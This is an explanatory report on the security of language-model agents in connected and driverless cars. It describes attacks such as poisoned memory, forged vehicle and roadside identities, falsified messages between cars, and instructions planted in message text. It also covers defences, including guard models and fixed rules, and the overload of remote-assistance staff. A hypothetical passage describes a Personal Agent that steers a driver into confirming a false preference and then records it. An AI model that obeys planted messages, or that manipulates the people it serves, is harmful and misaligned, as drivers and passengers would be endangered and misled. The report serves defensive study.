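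Key handling is a common weak point. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes a car whose communications unit contained fixed private keys. Testers used them to intercept the car's link with the manufacturer's cloud and put malicious code into an update package. Those keys protected the connection, so a separate signature on the package, made with a key that never leaves the manufacturer, could still have exposed the change. The car also accepted an old version of some firmware over the air. Old versions keep their valid signatures, so a car must also reject any with known flaws.

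A signature shows who released a tool, but not whether the tool is safe. The Gothenburg researchers scanned 20 open-source projects used in automotive software or its development and found 827 vulnerable libraries. A carmaker could unknowingly sign a tool that contains one of these libraries. Signing also doesn't prevent MemMorph, because every tool in that attack is genuine.

Minimal permissions help more there, because an agent that can read fault codes but cannot ask the car to pull over has no hazardous tool that a false memory could lead it to misuse. Limits on inputs help in the same way, such as a window tool that blocks requests to open a window fully at motorway speed. The software that runs the calls should enforce these limits, because a misled model may also ignore a rule in its instructions. When Long and Li put safety instructions into the agents' prompts, their attack still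 succeeded in 79.0% of cases.

Permissions only hold if an attacker cannot get around them. In July 2026, Kenwood patched seven flaws that contestants at Pwn2Own Automotive, a hacking competition, had found in one of its head units. According to VicOne's *From Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (2026), three of them let someone with limited access gain greater privileges, and the other four gave full control to anyone with physical access to the unit. *Harness* addresses this situation by placing the small part of the software that is allowed to control the vehicle in a protected area, which the rest of the Android system cannot tamper with even if compromised. This would probably not stop an agent with legitimate access from making a bad request, because the protected part would receive a valid command.

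Basu advises carmakers to keep the systems that control the vehicle strictly separate from infotainment and other connected systems. She also warns, in gHale's *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot* (2026), that people can trick in-car assistants into revealing information, so it matters what carmakers let the assistants access. Strict separation conflicts with some features carmakers want to sell. For example, Tesla's plan to let owners direct Full Self-Driving by talking to Grok requires a connection between the assistant and the driving system. The realistic choice for such a feature is a very narrow connection, such as one that accepts commands like "next left" or "park away from other cars" but no free text.

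Signatures, permissions and isolation work whether or not anyone is in the car, because the manufacturer sets them up in advance and software enforces them. Confirmation, in which the agent asks before doing something risky, needs a person to answer. It suits actions that are rare and easy to understand, such as unlocking the doors or sending the driver's location to a contact. Fixed software, not the agent, should write the confirmation question from the actual tool call, because a misled agent could describe the action wrongly.

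Under supervised driving, each request for confirmation also takes the driver's attention off the road, and a driver who gets many of them will start to agree without thinking. Confirmation does not work for the calls that FuncPoison attacked, because a driving agent may query its detection functions many times a minute, and no driver could approve each query or judge the answer in time.

A driverless car may have nobody to ask for confirmation, because it may be empty or its only passenger may be asleep or a child. An adult passenger can confirm a new destination, because that depends on what they want, but usually cannot judge whether a detection function is working. Remote staff could answer some questions if the car can wait.

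The carmaker therefore has to decide in advance what the car does when it gets no answer. Refusing is a sensible default for most risky actions, such as opening the doors when a voice outside asks. But after a crash, the same rule could keep an unconscious passenger locked in.

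## Identity spoofing: forged vehicles, roadside units and users

An agent that can open a locked car has to work out whether a voice outside belongs to the owner, a paramedic or a thief. An attacker who spoofs the identity of someone the agent is supposed to listen to doesn't have to poison its memory or tamper with its tools.

### Whom the car has to recognise

A car's agents may take input from six kinds of sender:

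- **Occupants** speak to the Personal Agent. The microphone also picks up the radio and any phone on loudspeaker, so the agent may attribute a request to the wrong person.
- **The owner** may do things a passenger may not, such as change stored preferences. If the car recognises the owner by a phone or an account, a thief who has either one gains the owner's authority.
- **Other agents** in the car pass on goals and summaries.
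- **Other vehicles** report where they are and how fast they are moving.
- **Roadside units**, which are fixed transmitters beside the road, announce speed limits, roadworks and traffic-light timings.
- **Remote staff** give guidance to driverless cars. Someone posing as them could direct a car with nobody in it, and an attacker can also disrupt the real staff by overloading them with requests.

Machines can prove their identity more easily than people can, because they can store a secret key and use it for every message. In road traffic, V2X messaging has the most developed system for proving identity this way.

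### What a certificate proves

In the American design, a car broadcasts a basic safety message up to ten times a second, with its position, speed and recent path. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes how receivers would know which senders to trust. The sending car signs each message with a private key and supplies a certificate, in which an authority confirms that the matching public key belongs to an enrolled device. Receivers check the signature and the certificate, so someone with a radio but no certificate cannot produce a message that passes.

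Roadside units have their own type of certificate. An attacker should not be able to announce a new speed limit with a key stolen from a private car, as long as the receiving car checks the certificate's type as well as the signature.

Cryptographic checks don't establish that a message is true. Medam (2026) points out in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* that a compromised car with valid credentials can broadcast a false position or hazard that passes every check. A car with a faulty sensor can do the same by accident.

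Brecht and colleagues foresaw this problem and called the result "authenticated bogus messages". They would let cars report suspicious senders to an authority, which can revoke a sender's certificates and distribute a list of revoked devices. This limits how long an attacker can continue, but it does not protect the first cars that receive the false message. They left the methods for detecting such senders to other work.

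### One transmitter posing as many cars

If a car used the same certificate for years, anyone with a few receivers could track it. The American design therefore gives each car many certificates that don't reveal its identity, and the car switches between them, for example every five minutes. A separate certificate for every five minutes of the year would come to 105,120 per car, which Brecht and colleagues considered too expensive to store. They chose to make at least 20 certificates valid at the same time, each for a week. For 300 million vehicles, that is

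20 × 52 × 300 million ≈ 312 billion certificates a year

This saves storage but makes a Sybil attack possible, in which one device poses as many. An attacker who extracts the keys from a single car could broadcast as 20 cars, all with valid signatures. The design relies on secure hardware in the car to prevent this.

An attacker with several identities can exploit a car that trusts a report more when several senders agree. Suppose each report of a blocked road has a 10% chance of being false. If three reports come from independent senders, the chance that all three are false is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If all three come from one transmitter, the chance is still one in ten. *The Key to Intelligent Transportation* (2016) describes an attack in which a compromised car sends several false hazard reports because a single one might not raise an alarm. *SECMACE* (2017) proposes a certificate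 system that stops a car from holding several valid identities at once, without relying on secure hardware in the car.

Another defence uses the radio signal. *Sybil-TraceGuard* (2026) considers attackers who simulate a traffic jam, report random movements under many names, or rebroadcast other cars' messages under forged identities. In each case, a single radio chip sends all the supposed cars' messages, which a receiver that measures the signal may be able to detect. This check has to happen before the messages reach the language-model agents, because an agent that gets only a text summary of the traffic cannot do it.

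### False roadside information and target speeds

In their second case study, Eslami and Yu used Llama 3.1 to test what happens when a false message reaches the agents. They supplied information that seemed to come from roadside infrastructure, such as a claim that maintenance work had cut the speed limit from 80 to 40 km/h. They then compared the Driving Strategy Agent's target speeds with and without the false information on a highway, an arterial road, a ring road and a residential street.

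On the highway, the target speed fell from about 90 to 36 km/h. In the residential street, where the false text referred to community initiatives, it fell from 45 to 9 km/h. The reduced speeds passed the safety check, as they did in the memory experiment.

The target speed on the highway was lower than the false limit of 40. As with the poisoned memory entry, the message seems to have made the model more cautious in general. It might overreact to a genuine roadworks notice in the same way, but the case study did not test this.

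A low speed can be dangerous even if the safety check accepts it. A car doing 36 km/h in 90 km/h traffic is 15 metres per second slower than the vehicles behind it. A driver 60 metres back has four seconds to brake or change lanes.

This study is even smaller than the memory experiment, with only four roads, and Eslami and Yu again put the false text into the system themselves.

### From a forged identity to a wrong strategy

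Eslami and Yu describe a chain from a forged identity to a pointless detour. In a hypothetical case, an attacker who has obtained a roadside unit's key falsely announces that a bridge is closed. The car's V2X software finds the signature valid and passes a summary to the agents.

The false identity has now led to agent communication poisoning, and the closure looks like any other fact about the road. The Driving Strategy Agent rules out the bridge and picks the best remaining route, which the safety check approves. The Personal Agent may then tell the occupant about the closure as though the car had confirmed it.

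An attacker with access to the car's internal network could also insert a message that seems to come from the Personal Agent, without sending any V2X message. This forgery would fail if the agents signed their messages to each other, but signatures would not help if the genuine Personal Agent had accepted a false claim.

False messages can cause crashes as well as milder results such as detours and slowdowns. *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) simulated a platoon, a line of cars that use shared data to follow one another. The fifth car received false messages that placed the three vehicles it was following 80 metres farther ahead than they were. It sped up and hit the fourth car 53 seconds after the attack began. A real car could avoid this particular crash by relying on its own radar instead of the messages, since radar can measure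 the gap to the vehicle directly in front.

### When cars describe the road to each other in words

Standard V2X safety messages consist mostly of numbers. Some researchers want cars to exchange ordinary sentences instead, because sentences can also convey intentions and doubts, for example that a pedestrian is about to cross but may hesitate. *SafeCoop* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, October 2025) tested how false messages affect such a system.

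The experiments used 32 difficult scenarios in the CARLA simulator, each with four cooperating cars driven by GPT-4.1-mini. The cars sent each other descriptions of the scene, nearby objects, and their own goals and intentions. Because "on the left" means something different to each car, the software first converted every description to the receiver's point of view.

The driving score combines progress with safety:

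driving score = percentage of route completed × penalty for each infraction

Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5 and hitting a vehicle multiplies it by 0.6. A car that completes 80% of its route and hits one vehicle therefore scores 48.

In the main attack, a language model rewrote the messages to invent or remove objects, misreport the weather, shift positions or add unsafe instructions. The researchers also tested lost messages, delayed or repeated messages, and falsified messages backed by forged identities.

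| Messages received | Driving score | Route completed | Pedestrians hit per km | Vehicles hit per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 55.94 | 72.07% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| None | 34.72 | 55.71% | 0.65 | 1.04 |
| Some lost | 39.60 | 58.02% | 0.88 | 1.49 |
| Delayed or repeated | 42.30 | 58.08% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Falsified | 30.31 | 42.63% | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Falsified, with forged identities | 35.13 | 49.32% | 0.54 | 0.72 |
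| Falsified, with defence | 51.27 | 62.53% | 0.40 | 0.49 |

Cars that received falsified messages had a lower driving score than cars that received none, because they completed much less of their routes. But they also hit fewer pedestrians and vehicles per kilometre. In this test, deception mainly kept cars from reaching their destinations, as it did in the experiments with vague instructions.

Forged identities did not make the attack stronger. The score was 30.31 with no forged identities, 35.13 with three, 37.78 with ten and 35.51 with twenty. Gao and colleagues suggest that longer input gives the model more computation before it answers, regardless of what the input means. To test this, they replaced the other cars' messages with meaningless characters, and the score rose from 34.72 with no characters to 40.02 with 4,096. With only 32 scenarios, some of these differences may be chance.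 The result also doesn't show that forged identities are harmless in other systems, since a system that counts matching reports would be more exposed to them.

The defence uses a stronger model, GPT-4.1, to check each sender in three ways. It looks for harmful or manipulative content, compares the message with the receiving car's front camera view, and compares it with other cars' messages and the sender's earlier ones. The car ignores any sender whose combined suspicion score is too high. Forged identities could outvote honest cars, so the system also compares each message separately with what the receiving car has observed.

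This raised the score under falsified messages from 30.31 to 51.27, close to the score with truthful messages. It helped much less against delayed and repeated messages, raising the score from 42.30 to 46.26. Such messages are hard to recognise because they were true when the sender wrote them.

The simulator makes the defence look more practical than it is, because it pauses until every model has answered. The checks took 0.7 to 3.1 seconds, depending on the model, and a real car at 50 km/h would travel 10 to 43 metres in that time. Gao and colleagues put the real-time requirement at 20 to 500 milliseconds. Switching to a smaller model does not easily solve this. GPT-4.1-mini needed 0.73 seconds and scored 14 out of 100 at identifying malicious senders, on a measure that penalises both missed attackers and false accusations. Gemini 2.5 Flash took about as long and scored 75.

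### Outputs that a program can check

SafeCoop relies on a language model to recognise bad messages, and an attacker may be able to mislead that model too. *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Dewangan and Msahli, August 2026) describes Guarded-V2X, a system that also restricts what a language model can do after it reads a message. It protects models that summarise roadside notices or advise traffic operators, where a validly signed message might contain an instruction planted in its free text.

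A rule-based filter and a small classifier first screen the incoming text. The main model may consult only documents from a signed collection and must answer in a fixed format. A program checks the answer and rejects any action or tool not on the approved list. Several judges, some of them language models, then vote on the proposed action. They receive only the type of action, a risk score and the name of the tool, so the attacker's wording never reaches them.

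Dewangan and Msahli tried 500 attacks that spread the harmful request over two turns of conversation, and none succeeded. Across all the types of attack they tested, fewer than 5% got through. The system wrongly blocked 2.7% of harmless messages, and its checks took no more than 118 milliseconds in 95% of cases. The large models used in the stress tests took more than four seconds to respond, so they may be too slow even if the checks are fast enough.

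It is less clear how much the guard improves security. The paper reports in one place that unguarded models failed in 0.6% of the two-turn attacks (3 of 500), but elsewhere it gives failure rates above 40% for some of the same models. A drop from three failures to zero could easily be due to chance. In an earlier stage, before calibration and without all the layers, 55% to 58% of direct attacks got past the guard. Most of the test messages were also synthetic.

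A format check also cannot show whether a well-formed answer is true. "Speed limit 40, maintenance work" would fit any sensible format, so Guarded-V2X would probably not have stopped the false roadside message in Eslami and Yu's case study. Dewangan and Msahli assume that nobody can forge signatures, and they do not use the system for steering, braking or collision avoidance.

The car needs other evidence to judge quickly whether a message is true. Medam proposes, but has not tested, a design in which software in the car takes no more than 10 milliseconds to accept, drop, quarantine or escalate each message. Doubtful messages would go to a roadside computer, which would compare them with sensor data from several cars within another 50 milliseconds. The design favours escalation because discarding a genuine emergency-braking alert is also dangerous.

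### When a driver can compare the message with the road

The risk assessment behind the American certificate system covered only applications that warn a driver. Its conclusion was that attacks on the system would not make collisions more likely than if the system didn't exist. According to Brecht and colleagues, the main risk was that drivers would get too many false warnings and switch the equipment off. The conclusion about collisions no longer holds if a message can change the car's target speed without the driver's involvement.

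As with a misread sign, a person who is driving can ignore a false speed limit, but a supervising driver may find that the car has already slowed. Aliebrahimi (2022), in *Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks*, put 20 people in a simulated Level 2 car and exposed each to four attacks, two on the car and two on the infrastructure. Most participants noticed the attacks, but only about half took over, and in one attack nobody did. They were more likely to act when the danger was familiar, such as a car failing to stop at a stop sign. Slowing down for a plausible reason looks less alarming, so even fewer drivers might intervene.

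The driver can also make this comparison only for what is in view. V2X messages are most useful for hazards beyond a bend or behind a lorry, where the driver has no better information than the car.

A driverless car has to make the comparison itself, and if it gets this wrong, the error can spread to other cars. Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, simulated traffic in which 374 of 1,870 vehicles could send false messages and 150 others changed speed in response to messages they received. In one sequence, a car reacted to a false message and then broadcast its new movement, which influenced another car. That broadcast was accurate and came from a genuine sender, so no check on identity or accuracy would have flagged it.

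Gaber and colleagues switched off message security, so their attackers correspond to insiders whose signatures would be valid. They also disabled the simulator's usual check for a safe following speed while cars were obeying message-based commands. The simulation is therefore better evidence of how a false message can spread through traffic than of how often it would cause a crash. A human driver behind the slow car might see that the road ahead is clear and overtake, but driverless cars would need software that can do the same.

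## What catches an error: the driver, remote staff and fixed rules

If a car's agents miss an error, a person or a fixed rule may still catch it before it does harm. A driver can compare the car's behaviour with what they see on the road. Remote staff can respond to queries from a driverless car, and the safety check compares each proposed manoeuvre with set limits. Each uses different information, so one may well catch an error that another misses.

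### Noticing, deciding and taking over

A supervising driver has to notice that something is wrong, decide that the car is mistaken, and then brake, steer or accelerate. The car keeps moving during all three steps. If the error calls for an emergency stop, the distance needed is

distance = speed × (time to notice + time to decide + time to act) + braking distance

At 50 km/h on a dry road, hard braking takes about 14 metres. If the three human steps take 1.5 seconds, the car stops in about 35 metres. If they take 4 seconds, it needs about 69 metres. These times are assumptions chosen for illustration, but in both cases the car travels farther during the human response than during braking.

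None of the experiments on poisoned, deceived or mistaken agents timed a driver taking over, so nobody yet has the measurements to apply the formula to these attacks. Aliebrahimi's small simulator study comes closest. More drivers noticed the attacks than took over, so some had difficulty deciding to act, and a louder alarm would not have helped them much.

The step at which the driver fails depends on the error. When a car accelerates towards a pedestrian, the driver may run out of time to act. When it takes a needless detour, the driver fails to decide to intervene. When a poisoned memory changes the car's behaviour slowly, the driver may never notice. Takeover time, which matters for the rating that automotive safety engineers call controllability, is therefore a poor guide to whether a driver will catch the less obvious attacks.

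### Why supervising is the weaker position

An agent's bad advice takes effect only if the person driving follows it, but a driver who is supervising has to step in to stop the agent's mistake. Suppose the agent wrongly decides to leave the motorway while the driver is looking at a child in the back seat. If the driver is steering, they miss the advice and stay on the motorway, but if they are supervising, the car is already on the exit ramp when they look up.

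A supervising driver can still make the car safer overall. For accidental errors, the rate that matters is

uncorrected errors per km = software errors per km × share the driver misses

If software makes one serious error every 1,000 km and the driver misses half of them, one error goes uncorrected every 2,000 km. If the software improves to one error every 10,000 km, and the driver relaxes because it hardly ever fails and now misses 90% of errors, one goes uncorrected about every 11,000 km. The car is then more than five times safer, even though the driver supervises it much less well.

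An attacker can choose when the error happens, so the software's low natural error rate gives no protection. In this example, the attack's chance of getting past the driver rises from 50% to 90% as the software improves. Better driving software could therefore make ordinary trips safer but deliberate attacks more likely to succeed. The numbers are invented, and the real size of the effect depends on how much drivers relax.

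The formula also treats the driver's lapses as unrelated to the software's errors, which is too optimistic. Fog makes it harder for both the camera and the driver to see, and a convincing fake sign can fool both.

People's beliefs about the system affect how closely they watch it. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the autonomous-vehicle industry, criticises Tesla for giving the name "Full Self-Driving" to a system that needs constant supervision. In January 2026, a judge at California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, asked companies whether it should restrict terms such as "robotaxi" and "self-driving" for rides in Level 2 cars. Waymo (2026) replied in a filing that operators should not use those terms for such rides and should tell passengers that the driver must monitor the car continuously and be ready to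 take control. Waymo sells driverless rides and has a commercial interest in the distinction, but Level 2 cars do need a driver to supervise them constantly.

### Who answers a driverless car's questions

A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, but its operator usually employs remote assistance staff. They mostly answer questions and don't drive.

Waymo described how its remote staff help its cars in a letter to Senator Markey in February 2026. The car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. The system passes the request to an available staff member with the right training, who might confirm what an object is or suggest a path around an obstacle. The driving software then decides whether to use the advice, and the staff member returns to a common pool. Waymo stresses that these staff do not watch particular cars for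 signs of trouble.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person for roughly 43 cars. About half work in the United States and half in the Philippines. A team based entirely in the United States handles collisions and contact with the police.

A signal takes a median of about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a US centre, and 250 milliseconds for the centres abroad. Someone must also be free, look at the scene and respond, which on average takes "a matter of seconds" in total, according to Waymo's letter. The car resolves most of its queries by itself before an answer arrives.

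Other companies set different limits on what staff may do:

- Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, allows only advice. If nobody answers, the truck has to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.
- May Mobility's staff can approve a choice that takes the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour, but the driving software must validate it first.
- Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, and may start only when it is stationary.
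- Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour. As of February 2026, staff had used it only in training.

All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff step in, so outsiders cannot work out how heavily the cars depend on them. His office's report covers transmission delay in more detail. The delay averaged between about 100 and 300 milliseconds one way at most of the companies that gave a figure, and the report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Such a delay hardly matters when a stationary car is waiting for advice, and the wait for a free member of staff can be far longer.

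More basically, remote staff normally learn of a problem only if the car sends a request. It may send one when it cannot determine whether a road is closed, but if it has accepted a forged closure message, it turns round without contacting anyone. Remote assistance is therefore a good safeguard against uncertainty but a poor one against the confident mistakes that most of the attacks on memory, messages and tools try to cause.

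### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but acknowledges that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation. The resulting backlog delayed answers and added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

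Waymo gave a fuller account to the Public Utilities Commission in January. Some traffic lights were out by noon, but Waymo reported no notable difficulty in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests rose well above their usual level, and some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff retrieved the cars manually after the rest.

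Dividing the 1,593 stops by the 7,000 crossings would give a misleading failure rate for dark traffic lights. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion or other drivers caused some of the stops, and that without a manual review nobody can be sure each car needed help.

The city's records support Waymo's account of long delays but suggest that the trouble started earlier and lasted longer. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. At about 2:20 p.m., firefighters arriving at the substation where the outage began had to move a Waymo out of their way. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., when Waymo had stopped taking passengers but still had cars on the road.

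An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. encountered a disabled Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. Another stationary Waymo held up a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, while the city documented at least four and believes it missed others. SFMTA acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the effect of the stranded cars from that of the power cut in its records.

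The backlog also delayed city dispatchers, who called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and spent most of the 2 hours and 36 minutes of calls on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatch centre received 3,978 emergency calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785. At a later city hearing, Waymo apologised and attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

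Waymo said that advice takes seconds on average less than three weeks after its filing about cars stuck at intersections. Both accounts can be true, because one bad evening hardly changes an average over months of short requests. But an average is the wrong measure for a safeguard that many cars may need at once. Senator Markey had also asked for worst-case delays, but Waymo supplied medians.

### Overload after the driver has gone

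Eslami and Yu score each of their fifteen threats from 4 to 16 by adding four ratings. Overwhelming the human in the loop is the only threat whose score falls when software takes over the driving. For agents with medium or high agency, its persistence rating drops by one point, which lowers the total from 8 to 7 and moves the threat from the medium band to the low one.

This threat concerns the occupant. An agent that is too cautious, or that an attacker has made uncertain, keeps asking for confirmation. The occupant starts giving hasty or inconsistent answers, and the Personal Agent records them as real preferences. On this reading, a lower score for driverless cars makes sense, because a passenger can ignore the questions and doesn't have to watch the road.

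The San Francisco case suggests that removing the driver shifts the threat to the remote staff, where one overload can affect hundreds of cars. When 829 cars each have a driver supervising them, a question to one driver doesn't delay the others. Remote staff are shared among cars, an efficient arrangement that fails if the cars all need help at once instead of at different times.

A small calculation shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose 20 staff are available and each answer takes 30 seconds, so that together they can handle 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, there is almost no queue. At 60 a minute, the backlog grows by

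60 − 40 = 20 requests a minute

After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and a car joining the queue will wait five minutes. The waiting cars may also block traffic and cause more cars to ask for help. An operator who has seen the system run smoothly at 30 requests a minute has little warning of such a backlog.

Nobody attacked Waymo's cars that evening, and none of the accounts names a language-model agent as a cause. But an attacker could get the same result without access to the staff or their computers, by triggering an event that makes many cars uncertain at once. A score of 7 therefore looks too low for a fleet that depends on shared human help.

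Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and its staff can now mark a region as having a blackout so that cars there ask for help less often. An attacker who forged this blackout message could make cars less likely to seek help, so it needs the same protection as any other command to the fleet.

These changes address one cause of a mass stoppage. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens of Waymos became stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco's Presidio on 4 July 2026, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. Loss of contact is another possible cause, and more staff would not help a car that cannot reach them. The December outage also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

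What the car does while it waits therefore matters as much as how soon someone answers. A car that stops in the middle of an intersection instead of deciding what to do may block an ambulance. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that a car awaiting help is properly Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a "minimal risk condition", the standard term for a safe fallback state. He wants SAE's definition to set a minimum for what counts as such a state.

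San Francisco wants the state to require each company to write an emergency plan that matches the size of its fleet and to test it with local agencies. Senator Markey has asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

### Wrong answers and leading questions

Quick answers can be wrong too. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car prompted remote staff to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. A staff member answered "No", according to a preliminary finding by the US accident investigator, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car then drove past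 the bus without crashing.

In this case, the remote staff member who was meant to catch errors introduced one after the software had acted correctly. Five other vehicles, driven by people, also passed the bus. The staff member was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff abroad does not explain the mistake. The investigators have not yet established the cause.

All seven companies told Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office considers the Austin case a reason to doubt this. A car can easily reject a suggested path that runs into a cyclist, because its own sensors contradict the suggestion. Rejecting a wrong answer is much harder when the car requested help because its sensor data was unclear.

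One remedy would be a rule that remote advice can make the car more cautious but cannot cancel a stop for a possible school bus while the bus's lights are flashing. The car would then sometimes wait for a parked bus with faulty lights, and someone would need another way to release the car. That delay seems acceptable near children, but applying the same rule at every dark traffic light would have made the December jam worse.

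The wording of an agent's question or explanation can also mislead the person who is supposed to check it. Eslami and Yu classify this as human manipulation. People who trust an agent examine its statements less closely, so how confident it sounds and what it emphasizes can affect their decisions. This can happen by accident or because an attacker has influenced the agent's messages.

A Personal Agent with a poisoned memory entry about speed might tell the driver, "I'm keeping to the gentler pace you prefer. Shall I continue?" A driver who is busy and doesn't remember expressing a preference may agree. The agent then has a real confirmation to support a false entry, and anyone who investigates later will find a record that the driver chose to go slowly. Eslami and Yu describe this loop, in which an agent helps to shape a preference and then records it as the user's own, but they did not test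 it.

Their scores for human manipulation are the same whether a human or software drives: 7, 11 and 12 for low, medium and high agency. This is plausible because a passenger can be persuaded as easily as a driver. But the consequences differ. A driver who believes a false explanation stops looking for an error, while a passenger may approve a wrong destination.

An agent can make checking easier by including the evidence for its conclusions. A driver who hears "The sign appears to show 30, but the map shows 80" knows what to look for, while "Slowing for roadworks" gives the driver nothing to test. Eslami and Yu recommend predictable, structured ways of asking for clarification and expressing uncertainty. Too much detail would add to the driver's workload, so an agent should probably reserve such messages for conflicts that affect the driving.

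Remote staff face a similar problem. A yes-or-no question is quick to answer, but it directs attention to one detail. Someone asked whether a bus has active signals may not consider whether the car should wait anyway. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't show whether the question's wording contributed to the mistake in Austin, but companies that measure staff by speed have good reason to find out.

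### What fixed rules stop and what they pass

The safety check in Eslami and Yu's design applies the same tests to every proposal, so fatigue and persuasive wording don't affect the result. The examples below show what those tests would do, assuming accurate sensor data.

| Proposal | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Move into a lane where another car is alongside | Stopped | The manoeuvre enters space that the car must keep clear |
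| Take a sharp bend at motorway speed | Stopped | The speed does not suit the shape of the road |
| Swerve abruptly to reach an exit | Stopped | The change in acceleration is too sudden |
| Drive at 36 km/h on a fast road | Passed | The speed is below every maximum |
| Avoid a bridge that is actually open | Passed | The other route is legal and clear |
| Drive to the wrong address | Passed | The rules do not cover the occupant's wishes |
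| Drive at 80 km/h where the true limit is 30 | Depends | The check needs a correct limit from a sign or map |

Fixed rules stop a proposed manoeuvre by comparing it with something the car can measure. They miss proposals that are wrong because of a fact or a wish that the rules don't include.

Eslami and Yu call the reduced speeds in their two case studies physically safe, but "within the check's limits" would be a better description, because whether a speed is safe depends on the surrounding traffic as well as on the car. At 36 km/h, a car can stop quickly and keeps well within its grip on the road, but much faster traffic may be approaching from behind. The space around the car may also be clear when the check runs and occupied a few seconds later.

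A fixed rule could take some account of this by comparing the target speed with the speed of nearby vehicles:

ratio = target speed / typical speed of nearby traffic

If other traffic moves at the speeds the agent chose before the attack, a rule that flags any ratio below 0.5 would catch the false roadside message on the highway (36/90 = 0.4) and in the residential street (9/45 = 0.2). It would miss the drop on another fast road in the same case study, where the target speed fell from 90 to 54 km/h, a ratio of 0.6.

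At genuine roadworks, other drivers slow down too, so the ratio stays near 1 and the rule doesn't interfere. But the rule cannot work on an empty road, and it would fail if the nearby cars were driverless and had all received the same false message. It would also need an exception for a car whose diagnostic system confirms a real fault.

A flag should not make the car speed up automatically, because the low speed might be right. The check could send the proposal back and require the Driving Strategy Agent to plan again without the unconfirmed message. This is still a fixed rule, and it requires no judgement about what the message means. Other errors, such as choosing the office in the south of the city when the occupant wanted the one in the north, give the check no ratio to test.

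### Another language model as a guard

Most errors that pass the safety check are errors of meaning, which a second language model might be able to recognize and flag. The main argument against adding one is that it would have the same weakness as the agent it guards.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organisations, recommends that designers treat the language model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a third-party program. Rules outside the model should determine which actions it may take. The paper recommends this because attackers repeatedly got past defences that relied on image-recognition models and have kept getting past those that rely on language models. It conjectures that persistent attackers will always be able to evade a model used to separate instructions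 from data.

The paper treats people as equally doubtful safeguards. A user may approve a request without understanding it, an administrator may set permissions too loosely, and a developer may make a mistake in the software that enforces them. Two of the eleven real attacks it analyses involved such human weaknesses.

But the paper also acknowledges the main objection to its argument, which is that enforcing a rule perfectly doesn't show that the rule expresses what people wanted. Translating a request in ordinary language into a precise rule remains an open research problem. A safety check can guarantee that the car never exceeds the speed limit it has on record, but if the record is false, the car can drive at the wrong speed without breaking that guarantee.

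In a small experiment reported in *CyberLLM*, Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues (2026) planted 47 security flaws in nine pieces of code modelled on real vehicle components. Fixed rules found 16 of the flaws, or 34%. When GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reviewed the code along with the rules' findings, the total rose to 33, or about 70%. Neither the rules alone nor the combination raised a false alarm on two clean pieces of code.

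The model could look for flaws that depend on how parts of a program interact, which simple pattern rules tend to miss. Yet the model and the rules both missed the same 14 flaws. Two clean files are too few to show that false alarms are rare, and unlike traffic, code doesn't change while a model examines it. The result supports using a model as an additional check, but it is weak evidence of how well one would judge driving decisions.

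CyberLLM also has a guard for actions, and its structure would suit a car better than a model acting alone. An action goes ahead only if

fixed rules allow it AND a separate model agrees

The model can therefore only add to the restrictions set by the fixed rules, so those rules still protect the system even if an attacker completely deceives the model. The benchmark measured how many flaws the system found, but it didn't test how well this guard judged actions.

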